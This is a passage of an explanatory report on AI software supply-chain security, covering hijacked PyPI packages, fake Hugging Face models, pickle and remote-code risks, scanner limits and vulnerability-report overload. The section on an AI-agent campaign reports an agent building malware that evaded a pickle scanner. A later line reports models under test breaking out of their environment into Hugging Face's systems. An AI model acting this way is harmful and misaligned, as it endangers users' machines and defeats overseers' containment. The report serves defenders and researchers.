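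The malware was discovered because it had a bug. The file in 1.82.8 started a new Python process to do its work, and that process ran the file again, starting another. The processes multiplied until they crashed an engineer's computer at FutureSearch, an AI research company. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the engineer traced the crash to LiteLLM and found that GitHub had no release matching the one on PyPI. FutureSearch alerted PyPI and the maintainers. Without the bug, the theft could have gone on longer.

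Public threads had helped people work out what was happening at Ultralytics, but somebody tried to stop this kind of discussion at LiteLLM. The owner's account closed the main GitHub thread as "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with useless comments. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the maintainer's accounts. Studies that collect developer discussions depend on threads like this one, and an attacker who controls a project can close them.

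Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first of 13 user reports. PyPI's figure is more credible, since PyPI runs the registry and LiteLLM's figure would mean the packages were removed before any user reported them.

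PyPI also counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installs a week, or around 1,700 a minute. Dividing the malicious downloads by the installs one would expect in 152 minutes gives:

119,000 / (1,700 × 152) ≈ 0.46

Nearly half of all installs probably took the newest version instead of one fixed in advance, which agrees with PyPI's estimate of 40 to 50%. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image used fixed versions.

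PyPI distinguishes these attacks from most of the malware it deals with, which arrives in typosquats and other new packages. In the LiteLLM attack, malware entered a package that already had millions of users, and the passwords it stole could give attackers access to other packages. On 27 March, three days after LiteLLM, a malicious release of the Python package telnyx appeared and stayed up for 3 hours and 42 minutes. A count of malicious packages would be nearly as misleading as a count of CVEs, because one hijacked package can matter more than hundreds of obscure fakes.

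### Impersonated models on Hugging Face

An attacker who can't hijack a popular project can copy one. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal details in text. By early May, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was at the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes it as a near-exact copy of OpenAI's page, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. Unlike the original, the copy told users to run a script.

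The script, `loader.py`, first printed fake training output to look like a real program. It then called a function, named as though it checked the files for tampering, that fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was stored there, the attackers could change the attack without touching the repository. On Windows, the command started a chain of downloads that requested administrator rights, set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the malware and installed a program that stole browser passwords, cookies, Discord accounts and cryptocurrency wallets. On Mac and Linux, the command failed without an error message.

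HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script. One account uploaded all six on 24 April and gave them names based on well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek. The antivirus warnings and odd scripts that developers report in discussion threads may sometimes be the first sign they see of an attack like this.

The copy received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. The attackers understood that many people choosing a model treat a high place on the trending list as a sign that others have checked the contents.

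### A campaign by an AI agent

A much smaller campaign in November 2026 may show what future attacks will look like. The security company JFrog attributes it to an AI agent, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). On 24 November, a new account published a supposed Llama model whose files were built to steal passwords. Its settings file directed the loading software to the attacker's Python code, which would run if a user allowed code from the repository. The attacker also hid the same code in two pickle files. The chat template, a small script that arranges messages for the model, contained code meant to escape the template's usual restrictions.

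Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the machine used to make it, evidently as a test. As designed, it posted the machine's secrets to Hugging Face. These included an OpenAI key, a database password and a task list from ARTEX, an agent for attacking computer systems, which was running on GPT-5.4. JFrog therefore has unusually direct evidence of how the malware was made, though it couldn't identify the person who directed the agent.

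The account went on to publish nine malformed repositories to test how software loads tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. Five hours after the first upload, it published a "Mistral" model with no weights. The second model left out the pickle files, so a scanner that looks for dangerous pickles had nothing to find, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached a real victim.

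Although the agent's blunder makes the campaign look amateurish, it took only a few hours to go from a clumsy first attempt to a version that avoided one common check, and an attacker can easily repeat that under other names. JFrog notes that AI agents also attacked the site in a different way in July 2026, when models under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems.

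### Extensions for AI agents

Agents can also install malware themselves. Extensions give them new abilities. These include tool servers, which connect agents to other programs through MCP, and skills, which are typically bundles of instructions and scripts for a particular job. HiddenLayer believes the flexibility of skills creates a new opening for supply-chain attacks.

The LiteLLM malware reached FutureSearch through a tool server. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* explains that the code editor Cursor started the server with uvx, a program that downloads Python packages and immediately runs them. The server needed LiteLLM but didn't specify a version, so uvx fetched the newest. The engineer sums up the cause as "No prompt injection, no LLM trickery, just an unpinned dependency".

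Nobody had tampered with the extension itself, and a user who read every line of its code would have found no malware. If the bicycle shop's programmer added a tool server to look up delivery times, she could be exposed in the same way without choosing to install LiteLLM.

An attacker who writes the extension has an even easier task, because users install it to give their agent access to something. A malicious skill may not need harmful code. It could consist of written instructions to copy a file of passwords into a message, and a scanner that searches for known malware would have little to detect. The FutureSearch case is not evidence of how common such extensions are, because an honest one caused it.

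### How far the reports can be trusted

Most of what outsiders know about these attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. ReversingLabs, for example, uses its account of the Ultralytics attack to show how its product would have flagged the package. Such companies have a commercial interest in finding attacks and presenting them as serious.

This is more a reason to doubt their sense of proportion than their basic facts. PyPI and the maintainers have confirmed how both package attacks happened, and neither gains from advertising them. Hugging Face accepted HiddenLayer's finding about the fake Privacy Filter and removed it. HiddenLayer also published digital fingerprints of the files, so other researchers can check whether they have the same malware. JFrog's account of the ARTEX campaign has less independent support, although Hugging Face disabled the repositories.

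The companies are sometimes more careful than the people who repeat their claims. HiddenLayer said the count of 244,000 downloads was almost certainly inflated, but TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* reported that the malware had gone to "more than 240,000 computers". In 2024, JFrog flagged roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden when loaded. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* reports that JFrog considered only 10 of them truly malicious, and that most of the flagged models looked like harmless demonstrations.

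| Attack | Published figure | What the figure counts | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics | About 60 million | All downloads of the package, including safe versions | Miners on users' machines, number unknown |
| LiteLLM | 119,000 (PyPI) or over 40,000 (InfoQ) | Downloads of malicious versions | A breach at Mercor and a crashed computer at FutureSearch |
| False Privacy Filter | About 244,000 | Downloads, almost certainly inflated | No named victim |
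| ARTEX campaign | 13 | Repositories that Hugging Face disabled | No known victim |

None of these figures is a count of victims. Even the two for LiteLLM differ widely, and the lower one comes from InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). An automated build may download the same package hundreds of times a day onto temporary machines that hold nothing worth stealing. But a single download can be copied to many machines inside a company, so the number of victims isn't necessarily lower than the number of downloads.

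Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was the first organisation to acknowledge a breach in this campaign, according to SANS (2026), a security training institute. It called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*), though it had little way of counting the others. An extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples. Mercor wouldn't say whether anyone had taken customer data. The size of even this best-known breach is uncertain, because Lapsus$ had a motive to exaggerate and Mercor had a motive to say little.

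There may be many more victims than have been confirmed, because attackers can use a stolen password weeks later, when its owner may have no idea where it leaked. The same uncertainty applies to accidental flaws. For example, the internet scan by Wang and colleagues couldn't show how many of the outdated services attackers had entered.

The claim that tampering does more harm overall is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence is much better for the narrower claim that a hijacked release of a popular package is more dangerous than a typical accidental flaw. The hijacked release delivers working malware to thousands of machines within hours, before any advisory exists. An attacker who learns of a flaw in an inference server still has to find the servers and break into them one at a time, even when the first attempt comes within half a day, as it did with LMDeploy.

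The two dangers are also hard to separate. The Ultralytics attacker got in through command injection, a very common flaw. A routine fix would arguably have prevented the first wave, which supports the view that ordinary flaws are the larger danger. But the flaw was in a build script that people who install the package never receive, so they couldn't have found it by checking their own software. The LiteLLM attack fits that view less well, because the maintainers' mistakes were in how they set up their build and stored their passwords, and no fix to LiteLLM's own code would have kept the attackers out.

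The Ultralytics maintainers had already made the routine repair in August 2024, after the security researcher Adnan Khan reported the script flaw. According to Nesbitt, a change reintroduced the flaw ten days after the advisory, and it was still there when the attacker arrived in December.

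## Whether reported problems are fixed and the fixes reach users

Ultralytics lost its fix ten days after announcing it. Even a fix that lasts helps nobody if the people running the faulty code never install it. Those who regard the flaws in AI projects as ordinary expect ordinary remedies to work, so their view depends on maintainers writing fixes and users receiving them. The maintainers of large packages mostly do write them. When a fix doesn't reach users, it is usually because projects that use the package haven't adopted it or because nobody updates the machines running it.

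### Vulnerable packages in 52 model repositories

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, examined 52 GitHub repositories for open language models, including ChatGLM, Qwen and StarCoder. (They are a different team from the one that catalogued bugs in inference engines.) They searched the code for statements that load packages and found 482 packages, 94 of which come with Python. The security company Snyk's database listed 890 vulnerabilities in these packages. Three packages had 632 of the vulnerabilities, or 71%: TensorFlow, the website toolkit Django and the server configuration tool Ansible.

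The flaws had been in a package for a median of 56.2 months before disclosure, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. Liu and colleagues suggest that the packages behind language models receive less scrutiny, but that is hard to believe of TensorFlow, one of the most closely examined. The earlier study also had less time for old flaws to come to light, which would shorten its median.

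The 56.2 months measure how long flaws went undisclosed. Once people knew about them, repairs came fairly quickly. Package maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure and fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days. The remaining 3.1%, mostly in less popular packages, never got a fix. Nearly half of the late fixes were for low-severity flaws, and most of those fixes probably came from one TensorFlow release that repaired 117 low-severity flaws at once.

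The model repositories did much worse, with only nine of the 52 (17.3%) having merged any change that dealt with a vulnerability. The researchers searched by keyword, read the 914 candidate changes they found and kept 100, 79 of which upgraded a dependency. Some repositories may have upgraded a package without mentioning security, so the true share is probably a little higher.

Half of the upgrades came within 11 days of a safe release, and the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day median is less encouraging than it looks because it leaves out repositories that never upgraded.

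### What the 75.8% counts

Liu and colleagues also report that 75.8% of the models with a dependency list (25 of 33 repositories) allowed at least one vulnerable version. Elsewhere, however, they count only 30 repositories with such a list. If 30 is correct and the 25 is too, the share is 83%. The 25 make up 48% of all 52 repositories, but for repositories without a list, the files don't show which versions people installed.

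The method also overstates how vulnerable some lists are. A list may name an exact version or allow a range, such as any version from 2.0 upwards. The researchers counted a range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version, although a fresh install would normally fetch the newest version allowed. By this measure, 28.5% of the ranges were vulnerable. The figure for exact versions, 19.8%, is more reliable because the installer can fetch only the version named.

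Some of these repositories are surely abandoned research code, but the paper gives only average creation dates and doesn't identify which ones are abandoned. The 30 repositories for models that generate text, like those behind chatbots, date from 2022 on average. The ten for models that mainly classify text date from 2019, and the 12 for models that turn one text into another, as in translation, date from 2020. Work on many of the older projects probably stopped when their authors finished the research papers they accompanied.

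Abandoned repositories raise the share of repositories that list vulnerable package versions and lower the share that ever merged a fix. They also matter less in practice. The bicycle shop's programmer, for example, downloads the model's weights and runs them on vLLM, so she never installs the packages listed in the original repository. Someone who copies the list to reproduce an old experiment does install them, but the program may never call the faulty function. The researchers didn't check whether it does.

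The study is therefore good evidence that people who publish models seldom maintain the accompanying code, but weaker evidence about systems in use. The internet scan by Wang and colleagues, in which 45.6% of services ran a version with a known flaw, is more informative about those systems.

### How one fix travels to a chatbot

vLLM's web interface uses Starlette, a Python package for handling web requests. In 2026 the security company X41 published an advisory about Starlette, and the record of a critical vLLM flaw cites it. The flaw let people use a vLLM server without the API key, or password, that its operator had set. It affected every version from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, which contains the fix.

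In this example, the bicycle shop runs an affected version. The table shows the fix's progress towards the shop's server. The first three rows describe real events, and the last two are invented.

| Stage | What has to happen | How far the fix gets |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Somebody warns the projects that use Starlette | X41 publishes its advisory |
| Framework | vLLM's maintainers release a safe version | They release 0.22.0 |
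| Distributor | Linux distributions that supply vLLM update their copies | NixOS matches the flaw to three of its vLLM packages, which its volunteers must then check |
| Application | The programmer changes the version that the chatbot's list names | **The fix stops here**, because the list names an older version |
| Installed copy | She rebuilds the server and restarts it | The old code keeps running |

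The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, can match a flaw to a package automatically, but somebody still has to supply a safe version. Even after the new version is on the disk, a running server keeps using the code it loaded when it started until somebody restarts it, a step that is easy to forget.

Fixes can also stop earlier on the way to users. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, had a memory flaw with a patch and a published exploit. A bug report at Debian, another Linux distribution, still listed Debian's copy as affected. In StarCoder's case, the fix stops at the model repository, whose list of required packages names exactly version 4.28.1 of Transformers and 4.65.0 of tqdm, a package that draws progress bars. Both versions have known flaws, and the installer will fetch them even when safer ones are available.

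### Why teams stay on old versions

Pinning means naming the exact version of software to install. It lets a team install the same version next month that it tested today, which matters a great deal in AI projects because much of their software has to match the hardware.

Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). PyTorch uses Nvidia's GPUs through a software layer called CUDA. Each PyTorch release supports particular CUDA versions, and each CUDA version needs a recent enough driver. Packages such as vLLM contain compiled GPU code that typically works with only one version of PyTorch.

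Suppose the shop needs a fix in PyTorch. Liu and colleagues mention a critical flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let a malicious weights file run code. A newer PyTorch may need a newer vLLM, which may need a newer version of Transformers, and its CUDA version may need a driver that the company renting out the server hasn't installed. The programmer then has to test the chatbot again, because changes in arithmetic or prompt handling can change its answers. She may reasonably put off a small security update that could take the chatbot offline for a day. Nguyen and colleagues found many reports of incompatibility, which suggests that her worry is realistic.

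Pins also protect people, as they protected users of LiteLLM's Docker image from the malicious releases. Some teams compromise by waiting a day or so before they accept any new release. That would have kept out the LiteLLM malware but been too slow for the LMDeploy flaw, which an attacker exploited about half a day after the advisory. A team could delay routine releases and accept urgent fixes immediately, but it would then need prompt, reliable warning that a fix is urgent.

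### More advisories than GitHub can check

Those warnings became much slower in 2026. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected every advisory that GitHub's staff had reviewed by 23 September. There were 10,492 from 2026, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 14,400, roughly four times the yearly total in 2023 to 2025.

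These figures cover all kinds of software, but the two projects with the most advisories are both AI projects. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can run programs on its user's computer, has 629, and TensorFlow has 421. OpenClaw accounts for only 6% of the 2026 total, so the rise would have been almost as steep without it.

GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that the company published 2,903 CVEs in 2025 and projects an increase of just over 50% for 2026 if the trend continued. Growth has been much faster than GitHub expected. *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), also from GitHub, reports almost 4,000 CVE requests in May alone. Private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May.

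GitHub's reviewers couldn't keep up, even though they published a record 1,560 advisories in May. A project's maintainers first publish an advisory on their own page. GitHub's staff then check the package name, the affected versions and the fix before adding a reviewed entry to the main database. This can take minutes if the details are complete, but many advisories name the wrong package or give no affected versions. The median wait for entries that took this route was 0.4 days for those that reached the database in January, 5.7 days for those in May, 29.3 in July and 41.4 in September.

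The delay matters because Dependabot bases its warnings on the reviewed entries. An attacker can read the maintainers' page on the first day, while the shop may get its automatic warning six weeks later. GitHub gives critical flaws priority, so the worst ones may wait less than the median suggests. The figures exclude flaws still in the queue on 23 September.

### AI-written reports, valid and worthless

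Part of the growth in reports comes from people who use language models to search for flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, April 2026) described "a seemingly unending deluge" of such reports to the open-source projects Stanley works on. Nobody has measured what share of all reports AI tools produce, or what share of those are valid, but there is clear evidence of both valid and invalid ones.

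The maintainer of Little CMS, a colour-management library, received repeated "high importance" reports about a flaw that didn't exist, according to the project's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026). The reports contained no steps to reproduce the flaw, and most of the senders never answered his emails.

Even a false report takes time to reject. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and that some now get hundreds at once. He says each takes two to eight hours of work. At that rate, a hundred reports would take one person between five and 20 40-hour weeks. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shut down his bug bounty program after a flood of reports.

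The best figures from an AI project come from OpenClaw. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, counts 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about 12 a day, in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*. The figures don't separate AI-written reports from others.

| Severity claimed | Reports | Published | Closed as invalid | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 109 | 14 | 95 | 87% |
| All others | 1,200 | 521 | 651 | 54% |

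The remaining 28 reports had neither outcome. Reporters who claim the highest severity appear less likely to be right, so claimed severity is a poor guide to what maintainers should read first. But 535 published flaws in under four months is a lot, and maintainers who ignored their inbox to avoid bad reports would have missed them.

Whether a report counts as "invalid" also depends on what the project promises. Steinberger complains of reports that amount to saying that an agent runs commands, which is what it is for. He also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, because the researchers had turned off OpenClaw's protections. OpenClaw assumes that one trusted person uses each agent. If the bicycle shop lets customers talk to an agent that can read its files, a customer who extracts a file has caused real harm, but the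 project could fairly close a report about it as invalid. The 746 rejected reports therefore probably include some accurate descriptions of dangerous setups as well as nonsense.

Some of the evidence that AI finds real flaws comes from companies that sell this service. AISLE, which uses AI to search for flaws, claims credit for about one in five of OpenClaw's advisories. More independent evidence comes from GitHub, which approved 91% to 94% of CVE requests throughout the surge, so the requests were not getting noticeably worse. But maintainers usually request a CVE only after accepting a report, so most invalid reports would already have been rejected.

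Duplicate reports are another sign that AI tools find real flaws. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) quotes Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team, who saw several people report the same issue. If different people's tools find the same flaw, an attacker's tool may find it too, which weakens the case for keeping the flaw secret while maintainers prepare a fix. In the same discussion, ROI AI (2026) quotes Stanley, who was tempted to give up secrecy altogether for flaws found by AI. ROI AI treats duplicates as a sign of which flaws to fix first and has called publishing the reports careless.

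This dispute affects how fixes reach users. In August 2025, vLLM began warning some operating system distributors about flaws before announcing them, according to *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025). The warning gives distributors time to prepare an updated package. If maintainers publish immediately, distributors and attackers learn of the flaw at the same time. The shop, which installs vLLM from PyPI, gets no early warning in either case.

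### How AI projects cope

Maintainers have responded mainly by asking more of the people who send reports. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* bars reports written entirely by AI and requires a working demonstration of the flaw. The volunteers who run the project ask for at least 90 days to prepare a fix. In January 2026 they also adopted a narrower definition of a vulnerability, proposed by ngxson (2026). Requiring a demonstration is sensible because running one is much quicker than checking a long argument. A narrower definition also saves time, but it can remove a real problem from the records without anyone fixing it.

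OpenClaw published a document that defines the software's trusted parties and expected behaviour, so that maintainers can close a bad report by pointing to the relevant rule. It also moved functions out of its core into plugins, partly to reduce the number of packages every user depends on. Some of the fixes removed features that ordinary users liked.

GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) describes how the maintainers handle code that AI agents send them. They ask for the conversation with the agent, screenshots and evidence of testing, use AI tools to review the code, and often finish the changes themselves. They have also become wary of relying on reputation, because some people copied other contributors' proposals to build a record of accepted work, which the project had treated as a sign that someone could be trusted.

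OpenClaw can do more than most projects because it has company support and some full-time staff. vLLM has more difficulty fixing flaws than finding them, so an audit without more people to fix issues would mainly add to the unfixed ones. When Derek_OSTIF offered to help arrange an audit in *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, the project welcomed the idea but replied that it most needed people to help fix the issues.

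### Repairs that coding agents write

AI agents might supply some of that labour. Segal and colleagues found 469 advisories that cite a code change with traces of a coding agent. In 448, an agent was credited, usually in the change's description. In the other 21, the change only added instructions or settings for an agent. The monthly share of such advisories rose from at most 1.1% before December 2025 to between 6.4% and 9.9% from July to September 2026. The true share is probably higher, because many people use an agent without saying so. How much of each repair the agent wrote is less clear. These advisories waited at least as long for GitHub's review as others from the same months, so agents may produce patches sooner, but they have not shortened the wait for review.

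An agent's repair can also add a new flaw. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) studied 675 security-related changes that agents had proposed on GitHub by August 2025. Projects merged 354 of them (52.4%). The researchers scanned the code before and after each change with Semgrep, a program that looks for risky patterns, and found that 104 of the 675 changes (15.4%) introduced at least one new warning.

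Review did little to filter out changes that introduced new Semgrep warnings. About 14% of the merged changes had a new warning, compared with 13% of the rejected ones, as calculated from the published breakdown. A Semgrep warning is not a confirmed flaw, the study had no comparison group of human-written repairs, and the agents of 2025 were weaker than current ones. Even so, projects merged about 50 changes that were meant to improve security but added a warning that reviewers could have found with a free scanner.

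## Whether a model can be checked before it is loaded

Free scanners exist for models as well as for code, and Hugging Face runs several of them on the files people upload. The bicycle shop's programmer can scan a model before loading it, much as she would check an email attachment, but how well this works depends largely on the file's format. Loading a file in some formats runs instructions that the model's author wrote, and a scanner has to predict what those instructions will do. Other formats hold only numbers and descriptive data, so far less can go wrong. But a model usually comes with other files, and some of these contain code or determine which code will run.

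### Pickle as a list of instructions

Pickle stores a Python object as a series of steps for rebuilding it. Python runs these steps with a small interpreter, which *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pickle Machine. The interpreter keeps its working data on a stack, where each step adds something to the top or takes something off it.

Suppose the shop saves the price of an inner tube, 4.99, as one of Python's exact decimal numbers. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the file contains these steps:

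1. Find `Decimal`, the function that makes decimal numbers, and put it on the stack.
2. Put the text `4.99` on the stack.
3. Wrap the text up as the function's input.
4. Call the function with that input, and put the result on the stack.
5. Stop, and return whatever is on top.

If somebody changes the name in step 1 to `print`, loading the file will display "4.99" on the screen. This is harmless, but the loader has run a function that the file's author chose. It would also have run a function that executes system commands if the author had named one.

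A pickle file is a program, and loading it to see what it contains runs it. A PyTorch model saved in this format contains steps for rebuilding its layers, along with the weights. Pickle is designed to call functions, so Python's developers can't remove the danger without breaking legitimate files. Security researchers have publicised the problem since 2011.

### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer replacement. The file begins with a header that lists the dimensions and position of each block of weights. The weights follow, and the loader copies them into memory. The format cannot name or call a function, so steps 1 and 4 in the example have no equivalent. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits support its reputation for security.

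Safetensors makes a model's weights safe to open, but it doesn't make them trustworthy. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained would work just as well from a safetensors file, since the trigger is in the weights. The format also covers only the weights. The model's settings, chat template and any Python code are in separate files, which may still be dangerous.

Most projects adopted the safetensors format with little effort. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of adoptions came through Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool. But 98.7% of the repositories that used the tool kept their old PyTorch files, so a user benefits only if her program loads the new file.

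### How many models still use pickle

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues counted the file formats in the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 44.9% of the repositories. They report that 21% had only pickle files, but they also give a count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories, which would be 27%. These included 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories.

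The pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors files had another 1.7 billion, but many of those users may have loaded only the safetensors copy. The first figure is therefore the better guide to how many people depend on pickle, though it includes automated downloads.

The count is more than a year old, and the share has probably changed. Most new large language models no longer use pickle. For example, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 in safetensors. However, Kellas and colleagues found people fine-tuning these models and publishing the results with a pickle file of training settings. The shop's programmer could avoid that file, since she doesn't need the training settings to run the chatbot.

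### Python files in a model's repository

Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, have a design that the standard libraries don't support, so their authors publish Python code along with the weights. To load such a model with the Transformers library, a user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The library then downloads the author's Python files and runs them with the same access to the computer as the user's own program.

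Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, found signs of custom loading code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%). They counted any repository that had the site's "custom code" tag or a file with one of several names typical of such code, so a few may not need it. Of these models, 64.4% generate text, and some are very popular.

Scanners designed for model files do little to check the code that would run when a model is loaded. Siddiq and colleagues ran four of them, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and got no findings in that code. This doesn't show that the code was safe, because these scanners look mainly for harmful instructions inside stored model files.

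General tools for checking Python code have the opposite problem. Bandit, one such tool, flagged code in 2,824 of the repositories, but about 78% of its findings were `assert` statements, which programmers use for routine checks and which are rarely dangerous. It also gave 3,803 more useful warnings about code that downloads something else from Hugging Face without verifying it. Someone who read every line in such a repository might still not know everything that would run.

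An attacker who takes over the author's account can also replace the code after someone has reviewed it, so the shop should pin the version its programmer read. A model that comes with its own code is in practice a software package and needs the same care as one from PyPI. The harmful part of the fake Privacy Filter that HiddenLayer found, for example, was a Python script.

### Settings that choose which code to run

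A model's settings can be dangerous even if its repository contains no code. For example, a settings file might name the kind of layer a model uses, and the library then finds the Python class with that name and creates an object from it. This lets programmers change the model without editing the library. But if the library accepts any name, whoever writes the settings can choose a function unrelated to models. The settings file can then do much the same things as steps 1 and 4 in the pickle example.

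In April 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found this mistake in the libraries NeMo from Nvidia, Uni2TS from Salesforce and FlexTok from Apple. According to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*, all three passed a model's metadata to the same outside library, which created whatever the metadata named. Safetensors would not have prevented this, because the harmful text was in the metadata, not the weights.

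| Library | Fix | CVE | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | Version 2.3.2 | CVE-2025-23304 | 7.8 |
| Uni2TS | July 2025 | CVE-2026-22584 | 9.8 |
| FlexTok | June 2025 | None mentioned | None mentioned |

As of December 2025, Palo Alto Networks knew of no attacks that had used the flaws. The year in the Uni2TS flaw's CVE identifier suggests that the flaw received it at least five months after the fix, so a tool that relied on CVEs would have missed the flaw until then.

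The three companies repaired their own libraries, but other programs may use the same shortcut. A safer design accepts only names from a fixed list of classes that a model could reasonably need. Metadata can still select among the library's parts but cannot call anything else on the computer.

### A check that was separate from the loading

Users of diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, expect it to refuse any code that comes with a model if they leave `trust_remote_code` off. In 2026, the security company Zafran showed that diffusers could fail to refuse such code. The library gets about seven million downloads a month.

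The library first checked the repository's settings to see whether the model needed custom code. Later, another part of the library determined which code to load. The results could differ, either because the two parts applied different rules or because the repository had changed in between. In both cases, the check found no custom code, but the library then ran some.

For decades, programmers have made the mistake of checking one thing and then using another. If a program checks one model but loads a different one, a more thorough check wouldn't help much.

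Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March. Hugging Face fixed them 43 days later, on 1 May, in version 0.38.0, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. The check now happens immediately before the code runs, however the library reached it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* lists three CVEs, with severity scores of 8.8, 8.8 and 7.5. One of them covers three variants of the flaw, including one that affected models already saved on the user's disk, so downloading a model and inspecting it before loading it would not have been a complete defence.

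Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged. The July break-in at Hugging Face exploited the way the site processed datasets. Zafran attributes that break-in and these flaws to the same weakness, which is that software treats the contents of a repository as passive data even when they can cause code to run.

### How scanners work and what they miss

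A static scanner reads a pickle file's instructions without running them. It lists the functions the file would import and compares them with a list of forbidden functions, or sometimes permitted ones. A dynamic scanner loads the model, preferably on an isolated machine, and records the program's system calls. Opening a network connection or starting another program would be suspicious, since loading a model rarely requires either.

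Kellas and colleagues compared one scanner of each kind with two restricted loaders on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. Restricted loaders block unapproved functions while a model loads.

| Tool | Type | Malicious models missed | Harmless models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static scanner | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic scanner | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | Restricted loader | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
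| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

ModelScan missed nine models. Five used harmful functions that were not on its list, and three loaded more material while running, which the scanner couldn't check in advance. The ninth would not have done any harm by itself. ModelTracer looked for only four kinds of request to the operating system. It didn't flag reading or writing files, so it missed models that used files to do harm.

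The miss rates probably understate how often scanners would miss new attacks. The researchers built two of the 84 malicious models. The other 82 came from earlier research in which scanners had found them on Hugging Face, so they can't include a model that nobody had detected.

In February 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs described two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. The models' pickle files were deliberately broken partway through. The scanner reported an error without detecting the dangerous functions before the break, but Python runs a pickle file's instructions in order, so it would run those functions before reaching the break. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the models had apparently been available for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner.

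The second case, from March 2026, rests on one researcher's account, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). A supposed Qwen2 model, which would have given an attacker remote control of the user's machine, got 108 downloads in three days. Each of Hugging Face's scanners either showed "No issue" or had not yet examined it. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, while even a small language model takes up hundreds of megabytes, so its size alone was a good reason not to load it.

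### Why so many warnings are false

A false alarm rate of 6.3% sounds low, but nearly all models are harmless, so even a low rate produces a great many false warnings. Suppose one model in a thousand is malicious. This is close to the 14 in 12,793 that, according to Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, ModelTracer found on Hugging Face. Among 100,000 models, 100 would then be malicious and 99,900 harmless. With the rates in the table, ModelScan would flag about 89 of the malicious models and 6,343 of the harmless ones:

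89 / (89 + 6,343) ≈ 1.4%

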